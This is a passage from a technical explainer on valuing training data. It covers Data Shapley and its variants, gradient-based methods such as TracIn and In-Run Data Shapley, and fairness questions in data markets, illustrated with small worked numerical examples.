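2. Add them one at a time, retrain the model after each addition, and credit the new example with the change in performance.
3. When performance comes close enough to that of the full dataset, stop and give every remaining example in this order a contribution of zero. The threshold comes from how much the score varies when one resamples the test set.
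4. Repeat with new orders, and average each example's contributions until the averages settle.

On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 points, small enough for exact computation, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true values. With 1,000 examples, a full pass takes 1,000 training runs, while a pass stopped a quarter of the way through takes 250. In Ghorbani and Zou's tests, values from passes stopped at that point had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with values from complete passes. Stopping early skips the runs that use the most data, so truncated estimates come mostly from models trained on small amounts of data.

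Jia and colleagues trained on random subsets and used each result to compare many pairs of examples. For n training examples, this reduced the number of training runs needed to estimate Shapley values with a guaranteed accuracy from roughly n² log n to n(log n)². They also tried replacing retraining with influence functions. On a small dataset of flower measurements, influence estimates made for many different subsets came close to the sampled Shapley values. Influence estimates made only for the full dataset correlated with those values but did not reproduce them.

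Some models don't require sampling. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) notes that an algorithm exists for computing exact Shapley values for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label a new example based on the most similar training examples. The algorithm only has to sort the training examples by their distance from each validation example.

Ghorbani and Zou's second approximation, Gradient Shapley, trains a model in a single pass, with one example per step, and credits each example with the change in performance at its step. The order in which examples arrive is therefore also the order of training. Its values had a correlation of 0.86 with those from truncated Monte Carlo on a breast cancer task, but only 0.57 and 0.62 on two image datasets with wrong labels. A later method, In-Run Data Shapley, is also designed for a single training run, according to *Shapley Value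 on Uncertain Data* (2026).

### The first experiments

Ghorbani and Zou first tested whether low values identify wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 600 out of 3,000 emails, and of 100 images in each of two sets of 1,000, one of flowers and one of clothing. They then checked the examples from lowest value to highest. In all three datasets, this found the wrong labels with fewer checks than ranking by leave-one-out effect. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flowers, where the model was a logistic regression, but did about as badly as random checking for the other two datasets.

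They also valued the records of 1,000 patients in UK Biobank, a large medical database, for predicting breast cancer, and did the same for skin cancer. Removing the highest-valued patients made the predictions worse, and removing the lowest-valued patients improved them. To choose new patients from a pool of 2,000, they trained a second model to predict a patient's value from their record. Adding the patients with the highest predicted values raised accuracy faster than adding patients at random.

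In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou valued whole medical centers. For colon cancer, the Nottingham center had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the full data, but at Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that this mismatch explains the negative value, but they did not test this by changing the data.

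Values can also help adapt a dataset to a new purpose. To train a model that classifies skin lesions, Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 images from a web search and valued them by how much each one helped the model classify images taken by specialists. Dropping the images with negative values and giving more weight to those with high values raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%. The same procedure raised a gender classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5% on a test set balanced by sex and skin color. Only 21% of that classifier's training images were of women, and all the images with negative values were of men.

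An example's Data Shapley value depends on the model, the performance measure and the dataset. Ghorbani and Zou ranked 22 medical centers by value for ten cancers, using three kinds of model. The average rank correlation was 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests but 0.32 between logistic regression and nearest neighbors, and for one cancer it was −0.17. Jia and colleagues varied the test set. As they added more images altered to cause errors, similarly altered training images gained value and ordinary ones lost it. According to *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026), noise in the validation set or a change in how well it covers the boundary between classes can shift the values even when the data come from the same distribution.

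An example's value depends on the choice of utility function, which is a problem for anyone who wants to pay people according to these values. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that small, defensible changes to the utility function can move substantial value from some examples to others, and that people can exploit this with little effort. An example's value also depends on the rest of the dataset, so Distributional Shapley, which *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) develops further, averages that value over many datasets that one might have drawn.

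### Different datasets with the same scores

Now suppose that the three data owners have no duplicates: owner 1 holds only A, owner 2 only B and owner 3 only C. Each adds 1/3 in every order, so each has a value of 1/3, exactly as before. The two utility functions are nevertheless different:

| Training data from | Accuracy without duplicates | Accuracy when 1 and 2 are duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
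| Owner 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owners 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Owners 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Owners 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

A buyer who can afford data from two owners and knows only the scores cannot tell which column applies. Any pair is equally good if there are no duplicates, but if owners 1 and 2 hold the same data, buying from both wastes half the money.

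Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For any list of Shapley values and two subsets to compare, there is a utility function with those values under which the first subset is at least as good as the second, and another with the same values under which the second is better. If a rule uses only the Shapley values to decide which subset is better, its worst-case probability of being right when the first is at least as good and its worst-case probability of being right when the second is better add up to at most 1. A coin toss reaches this limit because it is right with probability 0.5 in each case. Without assumptions about the utility function, then, no such rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

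This happens because Data Shapley reduces a utility function to one score per example. With 20 examples, it reduces 1,048,575 values, one for each nonempty subset, to 20 scores. Leave-one-out effects have the same limitation. They distinguish the two cases above, but other pairs of utility functions have identical leave-one-out effects.

### When high scores do select good data

The theorem covers every possible utility function, including many that no real learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also identified conditions under which selecting the highest-scoring examples is optimal.

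Suppose a dataset mixes clean and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set. If there are k clean examples, the k examples with the highest Data Shapley values form the best training set of that size. This helps explain why Data Shapley did well at finding flipped labels.

A broader condition is that performance has the form

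V(S) = f(w₀ + sum of the weights of the examples in S)

where each example has a fixed weight and f never decreases. Wang and colleagues call this a monotonically transformed modular function. If V has this form, the highest scores select the best subset of every size. The function f can flatten out, so the model can have diminishing returns from more data. But the order of the examples can't change: if one example is better than another as an addition to some subset, it can't be worse as an addition to a different one.

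The case with duplicate data violates this condition. Owner 1's data are more useful than owner 3's to a model with no other data (2/3 against 1/3), but less useful to a model that already has owner 2's data (2/3 against 1). Data Shapley is therefore safest for selection when the ranking of examples by usefulness doesn't depend on what the model has already learned.

Wang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on several datasets, comparing the subset of highest-scoring examples to 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On clean data, Data Shapley's subset did about as well as the average random subset and much worse than the best one. After they flipped a large share of the labels, Data Shapley's subset matched or beat the best random subset. They also fitted a function of the form above to the measured performance of many subsets. Data Shapley usually selected well when the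 fit was good, but its results varied widely when the fit was poor.

### Keeping a separate score for each validation example

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to averaging over the validation set. Two training examples can have the same score whether they help on the same validation examples or on different ones. Its method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley score for each validation example. This takes almost no extra computation, since measuring accuracy already requires checking each prediction.

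In the example of the three data owners, we can treat each source (A, B and C) as a single validation example. If owners 1 and 2 have duplicate data, each scores 1/2 on A, 1/2 on B and 0 on C. If they don't, owner 1 scores 1, 0 and 0, and owner 2 scores 0, 1 and 0. Owner 3 scores 0, 0 and 1 in both cases. Every owner's average is 1/3 with or without the duplication, so it can be detected only from the separate scores.

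NASH then chooses a training set by adding up the scores of its members on each validation example and applying a function with diminishing returns, such as 1 − exp(−λ × total). With λ = 1 and duplicates present, the calculation is:

| Owners chosen | Total on A | Total on B | Total on C | Sum of totals | NASH objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.42 |

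The plain sums are equal, but the NASH objective is higher for the pair that covers all three sources. For larger datasets, NASH builds the training set greedily, each time adding the example that raises the objective most.

The theory behind NASH assumes that no training example corrects a given validation prediction in some cases and spoils it in others. Under this assumption, a high total score makes a correct prediction likely. Tian and colleagues report that violations were rare in their data.

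In Tian and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression and fine-tuned language models, including Llama-2-7B, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. NASH still did best when they added wrong labels, although ordinary Data Shapley improved, as the earlier theory predicts. Once the scores are available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples takes less than a minute. Most of the computation still goes into the scores, and for the language models they used an approximation that avoids retraining.

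NASH's diminishing returns can represent redundancy, but not an example that becomes useful only after the model has learned from another. With nonnegative scores, adding data to the chosen set can reduce but not increase what a further example adds to the objective.

### Noise from retraining

In deep learning, V(S) varies with the random seed, so each marginal contribution is the difference between two noisy results. Suppose one example raises accuracy by 0.0001, and the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds is 0.005. It would take about 5,000 pairs of training runs just to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect.

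*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) measured how much randomness in training affects these values. It estimated the values of 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabeled, in five runs with different training seeds. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Data Shapley. The values of the mislabeled images also overlapped heavily with those of the others. Many earlier experiments had avoided this problem by using logistic regression with no randomness in training.

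The noise matters most for large subsets, where adding one example changes performance very little. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) found a related problem that occurs even without random seeds, because the result also depends on which other examples are in the subset. They flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 examples. In small subsets, clean examples contributed clearly more than mislabeled ones, but in subsets of more than about 150 examples, the contributions did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

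Beta Shapley changes how much each subset size counts. It has two parameters, and Beta(1, 1) is ordinary Data Shapley. Beta(16, 1) gives more weight to small subsets. Raising the second parameter shifts weight toward large subsets, and the value approaches the leave-one-out effect. With 200 training examples, the average subset size is about 100 for Data Shapley but only about 12 for Beta(16, 1).

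Kwon and Zou compared these methods on 15 datasets, using logistic regression. They measured the detection of wrong labels by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are really mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that the method flags. They also trained models on a quarter of the data, favoring examples with high values:

| Method | Average F1 for wrong labels | Average accuracy with a quarter of the data |
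|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random selection | not applicable | 0.722 |

Data Shapley did slightly better when the task was to remove bad examples from the full dataset one by one. Kwon and Zou attribute this to the weight Data Shapley gives to large subsets, which resemble the full dataset.

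Data Banzhaf, Wang and Jia's proposal, gives every subset the same weight. Most subsets contain about half of the data, so with 1,000 examples nearly all of the weight falls on sizes between 450 and 550. The value of an example is then simply

average performance of random subsets with the example − average performance of random subsets without it

Every training run contributes to the estimate for every example, because each subset either contains the example or doesn't. Wang and Jia proved that, among all methods that satisfy the first three axioms, this method tolerates the largest worst-case error in the measured performances before two clearly different examples can switch order. In the test with 20 images, the rank correlation between runs was 0.856.

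More stable rankings were not always better for finding mislabeled examples. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets, then flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. Flagging at random would give an F1 score of about 0.1. Data Banzhaf had the highest score on six datasets, but it averaged 0.33, compared with 0.35 for Data Shapley. Data Banzhaf did better when Wang and Jia used the values to decide how often to train on each example. The resulting models had the best or joint-best accuracy on 11 of the 13 datasets, though often by only about a percentage point.

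Both alternatives drop the efficiency axiom, so their values need not add up to the performance of the full dataset. This matters little for ranking examples, but it removes the direct way of dividing a payment. Dropping the axiom also means the weighting of subset sizes is no longer unique, so someone has to choose one.

That choice determines which states of the model count toward an example's value. Beta(16, 1) mostly measures what an example adds to a model trained on very little data, Data Banzhaf mostly measures what it adds to a model trained on about half of the dataset, and leave-one-out measures what it adds to a model trained on all the other examples. A developer with 200 labeled images who is considering one more needs the leave-one-out value, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

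## Why does the same example help at one point in training and not at another?

A training step changes a model in proportion to how wrong the model is on the training example. The change lowers the loss on a validation example only if the model is still wrong on that example too and its outputs on the two examples depend on the parameters in a similar way. The errors and this similarity change as the model learns, so the same training example can lower the validation loss a lot at one step and have no effect on it, or even raise it, at a later one.

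### The effect of a single step

Suppose a training step uses one example, z, with learning rate η. It moves the parameters by −η g(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. A small move changes the loss on a validation example q by about the dot product of q's gradient and the move, so

change in the loss on q ≈ −η g(q) · g(z)

Since a positive value here means that an example helps, we reverse the sign:

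step credit of z ≈ η g(q) · g(z)

The step credit is how much the validation loss falls at the step that uses the example, ignoring all later training. It is positive when the gradients of the example's loss and the validation loss point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles. A step on a batch uses the average gradient, so the formula splits into one term per example, each divided by the batch size.

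*Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (2025) credits this approach to Pruthi and colleagues, whose TracIn method (2020) adds up such terms over training. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), Wang, Mittal and colleagues showed that each term is also the example's Data Shapley value within its batch, as long as the approximation holds. The approximate contributions add up, so an example contributes the same amount regardless of which other examples from the batch are included.

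The formula is inexact because q's gradient changes during the step, and the error grows with the square of the learning rate. For GPT-2, Wang, Mittal and colleagues found that the error was generally below 10% of the true change in loss. Adding a term for the curvature of the validation loss brought the error below 4%.

### Error and sensitivity

By the chain rule, each gradient is the product of an output error and a sensitivity. The output error measures how far the model's output is from the target. If the loss is half the squared error, the output error is the prediction minus the target. For a language model, it is each token's predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. The sensitivity is how much the output on that example changes as each parameter increases.

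For a model with one output, the formula becomes

step credit ≈ η × (error on q) × (error on z) × (sensitivity on q · sensitivity on z)

The last factor, the alignment between the two examples, is called the empirical neural tangent kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny parameter update. With several outputs, the errors become lists of numbers and the alignment becomes a matrix, but the structure is the same. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derived a similar decomposition for classifiers, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to the fine-tuning of large language models.

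Alignment alone is a poor guide to usefulness because it ignores the labels. Li and colleagues mislabeled a fifth of a set of CIFAR-10 images, then tried to find the mislabeled ones by comparing each image with a set of trusted images. Ranking the images by alignment gave an average precision of 0.197, close to the roughly 0.2 expected from random guessing, while ranking them by the full gradient dot product gave 0.401.

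### What changes as the model learns

The error on a training example usually shrinks once the model has learned it. If a language model raises its probability for the correct token from 0.2 to 0.99, the error on that token shrinks from 0.8 to 0.01, and repeating the example produces a much smaller update. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) reports that training examples' scores converged sharply toward zero over repeated passes through the data, and that examples used in one pass often had a lower loss in later ones.

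The error on the validation example shrinks too, sometimes because of different training data. Once it reaches zero, a training example can be new to the model and still get no step credit, because no update can lower the validation loss further. An update can still raise it. Suppose the prediction is θ times x, the loss is half the squared error and the validation example is x = 1, y = 2. At θ = 2 its loss is zero. A training example with x = 1 and y = 3 has an error of −1, so with a learning rate of 0.5 it moves θ to 2.5 and raises the validation loss to 0.125. The formula gives this example zero credit because it uses only the slope of the validation loss, which is zero at the minimum.

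The alignment can change because the network's internal representations change. Consider a network whose prediction is a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and two examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inputs don't overlap, but both predictions depend on a. The sensitivities to w₁, w₂ and a are (a, 0, w₁) for the first example and (0, a, w₂) for the second, so their dot product is w₁w₂. If both weights are 1, the alignment is 1, and a small gradient update that raises one output also raises the other. If training later changes w₂ to −1, the alignment becomes −1, and a small gradient update that raises one output lowers the other.

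*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) found that the alignments in image classifiers changed rapidly early in training and more slowly afterwards. The slower changes still matter, because in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), predictions based on the alignments alone kept improving through most of training. Fine-tuning may be different. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of examples on one another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. Changes in an example's value during fine-tuning should therefore come mostly from the errors.

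Later training also determines how much of an example's effect survives. In the model with prediction θ times x, a step on any example with x = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5 gives

new θ = 0.5 × old θ + 0.5 × y

If two runs differ by 1 before this step, they differ by 0.5 after it, and after ten such steps they differ by less than 0.001. This is true for any value of y, so an earlier example loses its effect just as fast whether the later data repeat it or contradict it. In a larger model, later data whose loss depends on other parameters can leave the effect intact.

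*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early training text about quantum computing. The text's influence on the final model shrinks if many similar texts follow, and stays larger if it remains one of the few on the subject. The paper distinguishes this from forgetting, because the model may still retain information about quantum computing but would have learned nearly as much without the early text. Unrolling, the subject of the next section, measures how much of an example's effect is left by tracing it through every later training step.

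In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, a training step also changes which data the model collects next. *RL-IF* (2026) shows two samples from a simulated moon-landing task that looked harmful when judged locally but helped in the long run.

### Two identical examples

In one case with the same model, loss and learning rate, training starts at θ = 0 and uses two identical examples, A and then B, each with x = 1 and y = 2. The validation example also has x = 1 and y = 2.

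At the start, the prediction is 0 and the validation loss is 2. The gradient of A is −2, so the first step moves θ to 1 and the loss falls to 0.5. B now has a gradient of −1, so the second step moves θ to 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.125. A has lowered the loss by 1.5 and B by only 0.375. The alignment was 1 throughout, but both errors halved between the steps, which cut the credit to a quarter. (The one-step formula gives 2 and 0.5. Both are a third too high because the learning rate is large.)

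Four reasonable ways of valuing these examples give four different answers:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss at the example's own step | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Rise in final loss if the example is missing | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average contribution over both orders (Data Shapley) | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| Influence function after training to full convergence | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows how much each step of this run lowered the loss. The two numbers add up to 1.875, the total fall in the loss, so step credit is useful for finding out when the model improved and which data it was using at the time. A developer choosing the next batch also needs something like this measure, because the choice depends on what the current model still gets wrong. But step credit is a poor estimate of the effect of removing A. Without A, B's step would have started from θ = 0 and lowered the loss by 1.5 instead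 of 0.375. B would have made up 1.125 of the 1.5 credited to A, so the final loss would have been only 0.375 higher.

That difference is the leave-one-out effect, the right measure for deciding whether to drop one example from a run that will otherwise stay the same. The effects for the two copies add up to only 0.75, but dropping both would raise the final loss by 1.875.

Data Shapley averages an example's value when it arrives first and its value when it arrives second, which gives (1.5 + 0.375) ÷ 2 = 0.9375. This is suitable for dividing credit when the order doesn't matter.

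The influence function gives zero because the model fits both examples perfectly at θ = 2. Zero is the correct leave-one-out effect for a developer who will train to convergence, because either copy alone would bring θ to 2. At θ = 1.5, where the actual final model is, the formula gives 0.125 for each copy, a third of the true effect.

Li and colleagues found a similar disagreement in a real classifier, a logistic regression on images of clothing, where they could compute the quantities accurately. The ranking of training examples by their one-step effect was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by the influence function's response, but it was close to the ranking after five steps. The one-step and influence-function rankings disagreed because they measure different things, not because of calculation errors.

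### When a helpful example becomes harmful

A and B always help in this run, but by different amounts. A third example, C, has x = 1 and y = 1. Its target is half the correct value, so it might be a crude estimate or a partly wrong label.

At θ = 0, C moves the model to θ = 0.5, which lowers the validation loss by 0.875, from 2 to 1.125. At θ = 1.5, C moves the model back to θ = 1.25, which raises the validation loss by about 0.156, from 0.125 to about 0.281.

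The sign changes because training on C always moves θ toward 1, while the validation loss is lowest at θ = 2. Below 1, increasing θ reduces both losses. Between 1 and 2, the error on C is positive and the error on the validation example is still negative, so the product in the formula is negative.

Adding C to the run at three different points shows how the model state and later training combine:

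| When training uses C | Fall in loss at C's step | Fall in final loss due to C |
|---|---|---|
| Before A and B | 0.875 | 0.055 |
| Between A and B | 0 | 0 |
| After A and B | −0.156 | −0.156 |

Training on C first improves the model a lot, but A and B would have produced most of that improvement anyway. Training on C last damages the model, and no later example corrects the damage. A developer who scored C on the finished model would be right to leave it out of further training but wrong to conclude that it had been harmful from the start.

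Real networks also show such reversals. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), for instance, a dog example first helped a model learn about a sparrow and later hindered it.

### Valuing data at the stage where it enters

If the value of data depends on the model's state, a market for training data needs a rule for which state to use. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Data Value* that it should be the model's state when it was trained on the data. Many models are trained in several stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous one produced. Ordinary Data Shapley also averages over orders that never occurred, such as one that starts an untrained model on the last stage's data.

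Their example resembles A and B. In the first stage, one supplier's data add five units of performance. In the second stage, another supplier provides identical data, which add one more unit. If the second set would also have added five units to the original model, Data Shapley credits each supplier with three units.

Asymmetric Data Shapley, the alternative they propose, works as follows:

1. Use production records, such as checkpoint histories and processing logs, to sort the contributions into ordered groups.
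2. Keep all earlier groups in place when valuing a group.
3. Within the group, average each contribution over all possible orders, as in ordinary Data Shapley.

The two suppliers then get five units and one unit. The same rule gives A 1.5 and B 0.375 if they belong to successive stages, and 0.9375 each if they belong to the same group. Each group's values add up to what the group added to the model it started from. Zheng and colleagues proved that this is the only rule that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms adapted to the pipeline, in which symmetry applies only within groups.

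The rule also applies to services such as checking labels. Suppose a dataset raises accuracy by 10 points and an audit of its labels then adds 2. Ordinary Data Shapley requires a value for the audit without any data to check. If we assume that value is zero, it credits the data with 11 points and the audit with 1. The asymmetric version credits them with 10 and 2, and doesn't require a value for the audit alone.

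In 100 simulated markets, Zheng and colleagues added exact copies of the original data, which didn't change the model's performance. Under ordinary Data Shapley, the original suppliers' share of the total value fell to a half after one set of copies and to a third after two, whereas under the asymmetric version they kept all of it.

The evidence that these values improve decisions is more mixed. In one experiment, a simulated company bought data for fine-tuning a language model over 30 rounds. Each round offered three datasets of 50 product ratings, in which 30%, 60% or 90% of the ratings came from the wrong preferences. For all four language models tested, purchases guided by asymmetric Data Shapley led to the lowest final error, ahead of leave-one-out and random choice. However, the three datasets in a round formed a single group, so the method was the same as ordinary Data Shapley applied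 to the current checkpoint. The leave-one-out values also came from the current round. The result supports averaging over subsets, but the experiment doesn't test whether valuing data at the model's current state works better than ignoring that state.

A second experiment did compare the asymmetric and ordinary versions, in a setting where a company owned some raw data and had to choose among examples generated from them. On three datasets, the asymmetric rankings generally led to more accurate models. Ordinary Data Shapley counted information the company already had toward an example's value. The result supports valuing new data relative to the data already owned, although the experiment did not use a sequence of model checkpoints.

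### Should identical data earn different pay?

The obvious objection is that one supplier gets five times as much as the other for the same data. The two copies were also equally replaceable, since removing either one from the run with A and B raises the final loss by 0.375. Equal pay for equal data remains a common requirement, and *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) lists identical rewards for identical information among its conditions for fairness.

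The problem first became apparent in federated learning, where many data owners train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server usually picks a few owners and averages their updates. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) proposed calculating Shapley values within each round, relative to the model from earlier rounds, and summing them across rounds. The method guarantees equal treatment only within a round, and an owner the server did not pick receives no value for that round.

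In *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021), Fan, Fang and colleagues ran an experiment with ten owners of handwritten digit data, two of whom had identical data. The server picked three owners at random for each of ten training rounds. In 65% of the 50 repetitions, the values assigned to the two identical owners differed by more than half of the larger value. Although the two values are equal on average over many runs, the owners take part in only one run.

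To reduce the effect of luck in which owners the server picks, Fan and colleagues propose estimating what every group of owners would have contributed in every round, including those the server did not pick. They observe some of these contributions and fill in the rest using the similarities between owners and between neighboring rounds. In their experiments, this usually brought the values of identical owners closer together. An owner's data can still be worth more in one round than in another.

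One could treat the two-stage pipeline in the same way and ask what the second supplier's data would have added in the first stage. Asymmetric Data Shapley excludes this comparison because the data was never used in that stage. The dispute is therefore about whether suppliers should be paid for what their data did or for what it could have done at another stage, which no measurement of the model can settle.

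Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, defend higher rewards for early contributors on other grounds, namely that they take more risk and encourage others to join. Chen and colleagues require equal rewards for equally useful data only when the parties join at the same time, and joining earlier must never reduce a party's reward. However, parties whose data are each indispensable must get the same reward regardless of when they join.

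Asymmetric Data Shapley can violate both of the last two conditions. Suppose two datasets are useless separately but worth 1 together. The first to enter gets 0 because it adds nothing, and the second gets 1. Ordinary Data Shapley would give each 0.5. Suppliers therefore want to go last when their data depend on each other, but they want to go first when their data duplicate each other. Swapping two neighboring stages moves money from one to the other without changing the total, and for A and B the amount moved is 1.5 − 0.375 = 1.125. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent people from manipulating timestamps or records of where data came from.

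Unequal pay is easiest to defend when the order reflects a real dependency, as when someone copies a dataset and tries to sell the copy, and hardest within an ordinary shuffled training run, where a random seed decides which of two identical examples comes first. Zheng and colleagues accept that ordinary Data Shapley is appropriate when there is no good evidence for an order. Many multi-stage pipelines fall between these cases because the order is real, but the developer may have chosen it for convenience. A supplier could then lose most of their payment because the developer happened to use a competitor's data first.

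## How can an example's effect be followed through a training run?

Some methods value an example by adding up its step credits, one for each time training used it. This divides the total fall in validation loss among the training data. Other methods follow the change an example made at its own step through every later update to estimate how the finished model would differ if that step had skipped the example. Both use the model states of an actual run, but they can give very different values. In the run with two identical examples, A had a step credit of 1.5, while leaving it out raised the final loss by only 0.375.

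That run is a convenient test case for the methods below. The model predicts θ times x, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5. A, B and the validation example all have x = 1 and y = 2. Training on A moves θ from 0 to 1, and training on B then moves it to 1.5.

### Adding up step credits

Garima Pruthi, Frederick Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, begin with an ideal version of TracIn, in which an example's value is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used it. If each step uses one example, these values add up to exactly the fall in the loss over the whole run. Batches complicate this, because the examples in a batch change the loss together and there is no obvious way to split the change. TracIn therefore uses the first-order formula for the step credit, which has a separate term for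 each example:

TracIn value of z = sum, over the steps that used z, of (η/b) g(q) · g(z)

Here η is the learning rate, b is the batch size, and both gradients come from the model state at that step. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the approximate total for a batch had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in the loss.

Computing this sum for a query chosen after training would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version of TracIn instead uses a few saved checkpoints:

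sum, over the checkpoints, of η g(q) · g(z)

This checkpoint method assumes that training uses each example once between neighboring checkpoints. It also evaluates every example at every checkpoint, regardless of when training used it. With checkpoints at θ = 1 and θ = 1.5, A and B both score 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the scores don't reflect the difference between their step credits.

The checkpoint formula doesn't account for when an example was used in training. Pruthi and colleagues see some advantage in this, since the order of the data changes from run to run. They also point out that the formula works for an example that was never in the training data, estimating how much it would have helped if training had used it at each checkpoint. This is useful for judging new data, but the formula can't show whether an early or a late copy of an example did more for a particular model.

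The scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. Late checkpoints add little to the sum because the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. In the digit experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more informative than the same number spaced evenly.

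### Data Shapley within each step

In-Run Data Shapley, the method of Wang, Mittal and colleagues, also adds up contributions from individual steps, but it starts from a utility function for each step. With the sign chosen so that a positive value is helpful, the utility of a subset S of the batch is

U(S) = loss on q before the step − loss on q after a step that uses only the examples in S

An example's value is the sum of its Shapley values for all the steps that used it. By the efficiency axiom, the values of all the examples add up to the total fall in the loss.

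Each of these hypothetical steps starts from the state the actual run had reached. Ordinary Data Shapley retrains the model on each subset, so a missing example also changes the states from which later steps start. In-Run Data Shapley does not measure that part of the effect. For A and B, which belong to different steps, the exact In-Run values are 1.5 and 0.375, while ordinary Data Shapley gives each 0.9375.

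A batch of 32 examples has more than four billion subsets, so evaluating U for all of them is impractical. For a small step, however, the examples' contributions approximately add up, so to first order, each example's In-Run Data Shapley value at that step equals its term in the TracIn sum.

The first-order version has no way to represent redundancy within a batch. A second-order version adds the curvature of the query's loss, and the value of z for one step becomes

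(η/b) g(q) · g(z) − ½ (η/b)² g(z) · H_q (sum of the gradients in the batch)

where H_q is the Hessian of the loss on q. The second term grows when other examples in the batch push the model in the same direction as z, so similar examples share the credit.

Suppose A and B are in the same batch and the model starts at θ = 0. Both gradients are −2, and one step moves θ to 1, which lowers the validation loss from 2 to 0.5. The first-order formula credits each example with 1, for a total of 2, but the loss fell by only 1.5. The second-order term subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving 0.75, which is the exact Shapley value here. The first copy to join the batch would lower the loss by 0.875 and the second by a further 0.625, for an average of 0.75.

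The sum in the second term covers only the current batch, so a copy of z used a thousand steps earlier reduces z's credit only through its earlier effect on the model's parameters.

#### All the dot products from one backward pass

Training normally computes only the average gradient of a batch. Computing a separate gradient for each example would take one backward pass per example, which is much slower. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid these separate passes with what they call the ghost dot-product.

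In a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient for one example is the outer product of two vectors: a, the input to the layer, and d, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Each entry of the weight gradient is one entry of a times one entry of d. The dot product of two such gradients therefore factors:

gradient 1 · gradient 2 = (a₁ · a₂) × (d₁ · d₂)

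For example, if a₁ = (1, 2), a₂ = (3, 1), d₁ = (2, −1) and d₂ = (1, 1), then a₁ · a₂ = 5 and d₁ · d₂ = 1, and their product is 5. Writing out both 2-by-2 gradients, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results also gives 5. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the shortcut replaces two gradients of a million entries each with two pairs of vectors of length 1,000.

An ordinary backward pass already computes these vectors for each example, so the training program adds the query to the batch and runs one backward pass on the combined loss. It uses the vectors to calculate the dot product between the query's gradient and each training example's gradient, then updates the parameters using only the training examples. Similar factorizations exist for other types of layer.

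On GPT-2 small, training with the first-order scores ran almost as fast as ordinary training. The second-order scores need another backward pass, which roughly doubled the time. Both versions were more than 30 times faster than computing a separate gradient for each example. The main restriction is that the queries must be available before training starts. Otherwise, one has to approximate the scores from saved checkpoints, as TracIn does.

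### Carrying an effect to the end of training

Step credits don't show how much of an example's effect survives. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect of an example z at step t is

final loss on q if step t skips z − final loss on q in the actual run

Both runs have the same state before step t and use the same batches afterwards. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced this comparison in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* and called it SGD-influence (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). Computing it exactly would require a partial retraining for every training example, so they derived an estimate.

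Let δ be the parameters of the run that skips z minus the parameters of the actual run. Training on z moved the actual parameters by −(η/b) g(z). Without that move, the difference just after the step is

δ = (η/b) g(z)

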